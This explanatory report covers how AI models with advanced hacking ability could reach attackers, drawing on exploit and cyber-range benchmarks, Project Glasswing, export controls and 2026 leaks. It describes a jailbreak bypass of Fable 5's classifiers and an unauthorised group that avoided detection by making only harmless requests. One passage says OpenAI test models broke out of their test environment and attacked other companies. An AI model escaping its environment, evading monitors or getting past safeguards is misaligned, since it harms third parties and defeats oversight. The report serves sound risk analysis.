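# How AI models with advanced hacking ability could reach attackers

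## What the models can do and what an attacker could obtain

Since April 2026, some AI models have been able to find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was the first such model announced. Anthropic offered it to only about 50 companies. Its rival OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, which is even more capable, to the general public with safeguards against misuse.

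Both are closed models. The developer keeps the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and everyone else sends requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs. Developers rely on this arrangement to keep the hacking ability away from criminals and hostile states. It can fail if access leaks from the developer or a contractor, customers misuse or copy the model through the service, a state steals the weights, or an employee leaves knowing how to build the model. It also offers no protection against an equally capable model that someone else trains or publishes. The harm in any of these cases would depend on what the models can actually do and what the attacker obtains.

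### From a flaw to an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is a working method or program that does so. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit is often most of the work. A typical serious browser flaw lets a specially made web page cause the browser to read or write the wrong part of its memory, which usually only crashes it. To gain control, the attacker has to make the error produce a precise result repeatedly.

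*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits this work into 16 milestones on five levels. The attacker first needs an input that makes the program run the faulty code, and then one that triggers the flaw. At the third level, the attacker can read and write memory in a controlled way, but only inside the sandbox, a walled-off area that limits the damage a flaw can do. The fourth level extends this control to all of the program's memory, which includes working out where things are, since modern systems deliberately shuffle their memory layout. The fifth level is arbitrary code execution, where the program runs whatever instructions the attacker supplies.

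ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Chrome and several other browsers. All the flaws were reported in 2024 or later, and the protections that ship with V8 stay on during the tests. The flaws are hard to exploit, and Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of them. A model gets 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one action on the computer. The best of three runs counts.

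In May 2026, nearly every model that Lee and Brumley tested could reach the faulty lines of code, but the models differed in what they could do next. Anthropic's publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws, gained some control of memory inside the sandbox on 12, and escaped the sandbox on none. Mythos Preview triggered 37, gained control inside the sandbox on 35, escaped on 21, and achieved arbitrary code execution on 18. No public model achieved arbitrary code execution in the main test, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when run through OpenAI's own coding tool. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically had control inside the sandbox by turn 60 and finished between turns 110 and 200. Its runs cost about $204 each on average.

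The benchmark has three limits. Each model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the test measures how well a model builds exploits, not whether it can find flaws. The test also runs V8 in a stand-alone shell, whereas a real attack on a Chrome user would also have to get through the browser's outer sandbox. And it is becoming too easy for the strongest models. By July 2026 the strongest closed models reached code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026). GPT-6 Astra then scored 100%. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an overview of the release, OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from June to August 2026, too recent for the model to have seen in training, and Astra scored 39.0%. Some of that drop may be because the model had seen the older flaws, and some because the newer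 ones are harder, but the two scores alone can't show how much each contributed. The lower score is the better guide to what Astra could do with a newly disclosed flaw.

Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for it is more scattered. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It was strongest at reading source code and weaker at finding flaws that arise from how a live system is set up. Its judgement on broader questions, such as whether a command was safe to run, was mediocre.

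OpenAI (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability because, with the right tools and access, it can find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them. Such flaws are called zero-days because the software's maker has had no days to prepare a fix. According to expert assessments that noze quotes, the model used zero-days to run code in hardened browsers when its safeguards were off. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The expert assessments and Irregular's results don't fully agree, probably because "hardened" means different things in each.

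### From an exploit to an intrusion

One exploit gives an attacker control of one program on one machine. The attacker usually wants something beyond that machine, such as a customer database or control of the whole network. An intrusion therefore takes a long chain of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end it. The attacker maps the network, breaks into a machine, steals passwords or other credentials from it, uses those to move to the next machine, and repeats this until the target is in reach.

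"The Last Ones", a cyber range built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether a model can complete such a chain. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for staging whole attacks. This one has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, with nine milestones along the way. The model starts with a connection to the network but no credentials, so the range doesn't test whether it could get into the company's network in the first place.

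AISI and CAISI both also point out that no one defends the network in "The Last Ones" during the attack, that the network has no defensive tools, and that the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The builders also planted a path for the attacker to find. A model that completes the test has shown that it can take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside. Many real organisations have networks like this, though well-run ones don't.

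Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range "The Last Ones". In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, it finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could do before April 2025. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the attempts didn't really test its skill on the industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a later iteration of the same model can raise the estimate of what is possible without a new release. Tracking the danger by release dates can therefore miss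 such improvements.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how quickly models' hacking ability is growing. AISI took a set of self-contained hacking tasks, estimated how long each would take a human expert, and calculated the task length at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length models could handle at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. At the newer rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year, rather than nearly threefold.

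The 4.7-month estimate is rough. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and just six tasks take eight hours or more. Still, the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, so the results understate what the models can do. The larger problem is that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both beat the trend by a wide margin, solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure how far ahead they are. AISI leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend or a single jump.

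AISI responded by building a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The work took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). This time nobody planted a way in. The network had automated protection on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

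*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model use. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The testers seem to have been most surprised by how the models worked. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

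*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports AISI's many cautions about the test. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack in progress. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The goal was narrow, and the network was small and lacked the cloud services that most companies now use. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, although real networks are full of misconfigured routers and the models found this one without a hint. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Irregular's tests give a small indication of how well the models can evade detection, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Nearly all of the measured progress has been in breaking in rather than staying hidden.

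### Five things an attacker might obtain

When people speak of a dangerous model "getting out", they can mean quite different things. An attacker might obtain:

| What the attacker has | Can the developer monitor its use? | Can the developer withdraw it? | Will the developer learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes | Often, but not always in time |
| The weights | No | No | Only by detecting the theft |
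| The know-how to train such a model | No | No | Sometimes, usually late |
| Vulnerabilities the model has already found | No | Only by getting them fixed | Rarely |
| An equal model from elsewhere | No | No | When its maker announces it, or when an attack reveals it |

Hosted access means using the model through the developer's or a partner's service. The safeguards stay on, which limits what an attacker can do. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor. Monitoring has to catch the requests the model doesn't refuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a case in which such monitoring worked. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations.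 The group, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, had already got into a few of them.

A developer can also cut off access within days, though not always for only the intended users. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The same weakness helps attackers, because a developer does not necessarily know who is behind an account. In November the NCSC named "illegal API resellers", who resell access to a model's service without permission, as one driver of a rise in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

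Someone who steals a model's weights escapes all of these controls. The thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply, and retrain it until it stops refusing. AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, so the models' scores are closer to what a thief would have than to what a customer gets. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so a developer that misses the theft itself may see no other sign of it. The thief still needs a lot of specialised hardware to run a large model, which a state can supply more easily than a criminal gang. The stolen model's lead over what anyone can get legally will also shrink as other models improve, and it won't last long if abilities really double every five months or so.

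The know-how to train such a model consists of methods, code and experience, partly in documents and partly in people's heads. A court can punish someone for taking it but can't make them forget it. To use it in an attack, the holder must first train a model, which takes enormous computing power. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, about 90% of the computing power used for the leading models is in the United States and China. The know-how is therefore close to useless to most criminals, but it may be more useful than the weights to a state with the hardware, because it also helps with the next model. An intermediate case is distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to give it some of the same abilities. The original model's developer can see the requests used for this, though it may not recognise their purpose, and it can't control the resulting model.

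An attacker could also obtain the list of flaws that a model has already found, a risk people tend to overlook. Logan Graham of Anthropic said that the company's partners used Mythos Preview to find "many thousands" of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, by their own estimate, in a few weeks. Anyone who got such a list before the fixes were out could use it without access to the model. The developer's only remedy is to have the flaws fixed quickly, which software makers are now trying to do. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it reveals where the flaw was. ExploitBench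 gives a model a flaw and its patch, and an attacker with a strong enough model can start from the same information on the day the update comes out. If an attack follows, it will be hard to tell whether the attacker had the list, read the patch or found the flaw independently.

An attacker could obtain an equally capable model from elsewhere without any leak, and the first developer could not prevent this by guarding its own model. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model to complete "The Last Ones". GPT-5.5 completed it within weeks, and by the summer CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had done so. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, completed it once in ten attempts. The kind of model an attacker has matters greatly because a closed model's developer watches the accounts that use it, while nobody watches an open-weight model on a private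 machine or a model that a state has trained in secret.

Attackers have not needed the strongest models so far. In September 2026, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the falling cost of such attacks to freely available hacking software combined with resold access or cheap open models, and said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

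## Restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to organisations that write or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that look after critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The first group included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic on 2 June,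 announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, and these industries were better represented among them. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. All members used the model through Anthropic's service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic kept the weights.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

According to the announcement, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. The developers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

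By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no total for how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

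Anthropic did publish figures for open-source software, which has code that anyone may read and reuse and is often maintained by volunteers. It scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The table shows what had happened to the serious flaws by 22 May.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
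| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that were also high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed (90.6% of the checked cases) but often overrated how serious it was. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and about 1% of all the serious ones the model had flagged. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a rate of about 6% of reported flaws for the same date (97 patches for 1,596 flaws), apparently because it also counts less serious ones.

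Timing explains some of this. By convention, software makers get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and that period had not yet run out. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers released without announcing them. But it acknowledged that the maintainers were overloaded. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

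Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The worst delays are therefore in open-source software, which companies everywhere build into their products.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies could release them without safeguards. Attackers would then be able to search the world's software for flaws as easily as defenders can. If defenders get such a model first, they can repair the flaws it finds, leaving fewer for attackers who later get an equal model. The benefit comes entirely from the repairs, because a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed is just as useful to an attacker.

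The argument assumes that defenders patch faster than attackers catch up. From the announcement to 22 May, maintainers fixed about 12 of the reported serious flaws a week. At that pace, they would need more than six years to fix the roughly 3,900 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic expected to confirm. The pace should have picked up as the 90-day deadlines approached, but it would have had to rise more than sixfold for them to fix all of these flaws within a year. Users also have to install each patch, which often takes them a long time.

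Defenders keep their head start until attackers can freely use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, most likely an open-weight one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" within weeks of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI runs it with safeguards. The head start therefore lasts about as long as the lag, the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

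The argument also assumes that access stays confined. An attacker who gets into the programme has the defenders' tool at once and doesn't need to wait for patches. Outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview that same April. Access also becomes harder to confine as the programme grows. Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will probably need the most advanced tools, and nobody can vet that many users as carefully as the first 50.

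Restricted release also assumes, less obviously, that one round of repairs will last. Mozilla's experience suggests that it may not. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Firefox after an earlier model had searched the browser, and a stronger model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Defenders would then need a new head start with each big improvement in the models.

### Objections to the programme

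In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while it withheld the details and almost none of the flaws had been patched.

His argument about finding flaws has some merit. Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. There is much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws, especially its wide lead over public models in ExploitBench. Anthropic supported that benchmark's development, but Mythos Preview also came out ahead in AISI's tests.

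Withholding the details of unfixed flaws is also reasonable, because publishing them would help attackers. For many of these flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will later let anyone check that it had the details in April. Hashes can't show how serious the flaws are or whether anyone has fixed them, so Schneier's complaint about the totals still applies. But a restriction can be good publicity and still be justified. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defended the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

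Another worry is that Glasswing let one private company decide who could defend themselves with the best available tool. Most of the launch partners were large American technology companies. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might eventually take over such work. Glasswing's expansion in June made the group more varied, but Anthropic still chose the members.

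The programme also left out most defenders. A hospital outside it, for example, could not use the model to check its own systems. Anthropic says it chose organisations whose code many others rely on, so that one repair protects many people. It estimates that, for most of the new members, a major attack on that member could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good answer for shared software such as Firefox or Linux, but it doesn't help with programs that the hospital wrote for itself. A hospital that installs updates months late may be worse off, because attackers can study each patch to find the flaw it fixed.

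### Wider access at OpenAI

A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI chose a larger group of users when it opened its vetting programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The programme had started in February and uses automated identity checks. Approved users get versions of OpenAI's models that refuse less security work. Those in the highest tiers can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse even less and to analyse programs without their source code. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

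The two companies' approaches were closer in practice than this suggests. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also warned that it might restrict customers whose use it could not monitor well, such as those who reach the model through another company's platform. GPT-5.4 had only a "High" rating for cyber capability, below the "Critical" rating that OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra, so a mistake in vetting would have done less harm. OpenAI kept the programme for GPT-5.5 and continued to restrict some requests even from verified defenders.

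OpenAI's approach reaches many small defenders that Glasswing left out, but it checks each of them less thoroughly. Verifying someone's identity shows who opened an account, but not what that person will do with it or who else will use it. Thousands of accounts also give attackers more to steal or buy.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview publicly. On 2 June, it wrote that it still had not developed them. On 9 June, it released such a model to the public.

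Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that redirect requests on some topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

Anthropic had written on 2 June that the safeguards needed to be both strong and precise. It seems to have made the release possible by accepting less precision. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, monitor the exchange between the user and Fable 5 and block whatever looks like dangerous hacking work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well, so that a user who finds a small gap in the filter will usually get only something harmless through it. Anthropic said at the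 launch that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though the rate must be much higher for people who work in security.

This split limits what customers can do, but it would hardly hinder someone who stole the weights, because the classifiers are separate from the main model. Whichever version the weights came from, the stolen model would be at least as dangerous as Mythos 5.

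### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order was an "is-informed letter", which lets the department require a licence from a particular company without writing a general rule. It covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department's stated reason was the danger that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), which cites a Reuters report.

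The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic called the method a narrow bypass that had revealed only minor flaws in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Meanwhile, it complied by switching both models off for everyone.

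Anthropic reports that it later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

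On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models for testing and faster warnings about misuse.

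Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can discover them. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique that set off the order would score very low on added ability.

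Nationality was a poor way to separate attackers from defenders, because an attacker can use an American's account and many of Glasswing's newest members were abroad. When the public regained access to Fable 5, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its wider group of partners in the United States and other countries.

The order also raised the legal question of whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a model a request and receives an answer (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Lifting the order did not settle the matter. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

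### Wider vetting, then a pause

Anthropic's vetting became more like OpenAI's during the autumn. On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work. Glasswing members moved into a tier called Specialized Access.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the same arrangement for the current models. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to it and $40 per million it produces, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview, which cost $25 and $125 seven months earlier. Over those seven months, Anthropic also made this kind of model easier to get.

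Anthropic became more cautious three weeks later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), repeated his view that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he argued that developers needed to slow down enough to manage the risks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

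Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He was ready to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company is also replacing other suppliers' software components with its own code to make the weights harder to steal, and plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

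The pause in releases keeps new models away from customers who might misuse them, but it doesn't protect a finished model from theft. The training delay does, because a model can't be stolen before it exists. People disagree about how much the delay helps. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

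Lifland's estimate covers when dangerous models will arrive, though, not how well Anthropic will guard them. If the engineers use the six weeks to finish protections that would otherwise have come after training began, the delay could help prevent theft more than one would expect from an estimate of two or three days. It wouldn't protect against an equally capable model from a developer that didn't slow down. OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

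## Leaks from the laboratory and its contractors

A developer that restricts a model to chosen partners can still lose control of it by accident. In 2026, Anthropic exposed details of Mythos Preview before announcing it, a group of outsiders gained access to the model through a contractor, and OpenAI's test models broke out of their test environment and attacked other companies. No employee of either developer stole anything. The harm varied a good deal because the first incident revealed only information, the second let outsiders use a model, and the third involved actions by the models themselves.

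### Information: the unpublished files of March 2026

On 26 March 2026, twelve days before the launch of Mythos Preview, the magazine Fortune told Anthropic that anyone could read unpublished files from its website. Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge security researcher who examined the files for Fortune, counted close to 3,000. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, traces the exposure to Anthropic's web content system, which made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to do that for some files. Anthropic cut off public access the same day and blamed human error.

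Most of the files were leftovers such as banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. In it, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders early access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The company then confirmed that it was testing such a model with a few customers. Five days later it made another mistake and released the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

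Neither mistake let anyone use Mythos. Anthropic said the March files did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture, and the other leak exposed the source code of a coding tool, not the weights of the model behind it. An attacker who read the draft learned that the model existed, what Anthropic thought it could do and roughly who would get it first. Anthropic published nearly all of that on 7 April, so the attacker gained little beyond twelve days' notice.

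Two basic errors in a week look bad for a company that has to guard something as valuable as Mythos. But a website's publishing system has little in common with the storage for model weights, so a mistake in one is weak evidence about the security of the other.

### Access: the Discord group of April 2026

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord started using Mythos Preview without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the group had used the model regularly since launch day. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*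 (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access in April, but the claim that access began on launch day probably depends more on the source's word.

Accounts differ on how the group got in. SiliconANGLE reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group located the model by combining that member's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* emphasizes a lucky guess at the model's web address. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group started with the contractor's access and then used the Mercor material to help guess where to look. This last account reconciles the other two and suggests that the contractor's login gave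 access to more than the contractor's job required.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". By 22 April it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, but this was an interim finding, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a final one. Two of the source's claims therefore remain unresolved. The source said that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic did not address in its quoted statement, and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after getting in.

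The group had hosted access, which Anthropic could monitor and withdraw. There are no reports that the model's weights left Anthropic's control, though some headlines said that the group had "leaked" the model.

The monitoring may not have worked well. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the group from journalists. The group used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, and SiliconANGLE adds that it reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice it. Filters that look for dangerous requests can't catch an intruder who makes only harmless ones. To find such an intruder, the developer has to check who is using an account and from where, and in this case the account belonged to another company. A criminal could have made only harmless requests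 for weeks and then used the model for a single attack.

David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. He offered no evidence that China had, though the group's success shows that a well-resourced spy service could probably have got in the same way.

### How exposure grows with each partner

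Lindner's better argument was that each company Anthropic added made a leak more likely. He said thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, and an attacker needs only one careless employee or one stolen password. Leaks can also come from organisations that are not Glasswing partners. The contractor in April had access because it tested models for Anthropic, and SiliconANGLE reported that the US National Security Agency and CAISI also had access.

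Suppose that each organisation has a probability *p* of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* organisations leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Nobody has published a measured value for *p*, so the table assumes 1% and, for comparison, a much more optimistic 0.1%.

| Organisations with access | Chance of at least one leak a year if *p* = 0.1% | Chance if *p* = 1% |
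|---|---|---|
| 50 (roughly Glasswing at launch) | 5% | 39% |
| 200 (roughly Glasswing after June) | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

If each partner has a 1% chance of a leak each year, at least one leak becomes more likely than not once there are about 70 partners. To keep the yearly chance of any leak below 10%, each of 50 partners would need a risk under about 0.2%, and each of 200 partners a risk under about 0.05%. So when Anthropic quadrupled the number of partners, the risk at each one had to fall to about a quarter to keep the overall risk the same. Anthropic required the new partners to meet its security standards first, but outsiders can't tell how much that lowered the risk.

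The assumption that partners leak independently is certainly wrong, because they share contractors, cloud services and software, and a breach at one supplier (such as Mercor) can expose several of them together. For a given *p*, this makes the chance of at least one leak lower than in the table, but any leak is likely to involve more organisations. The average number of leaking organisations is still *n* times *p*. If *p* is 1%, that is one every two years for 50 partners and two a year for 200.

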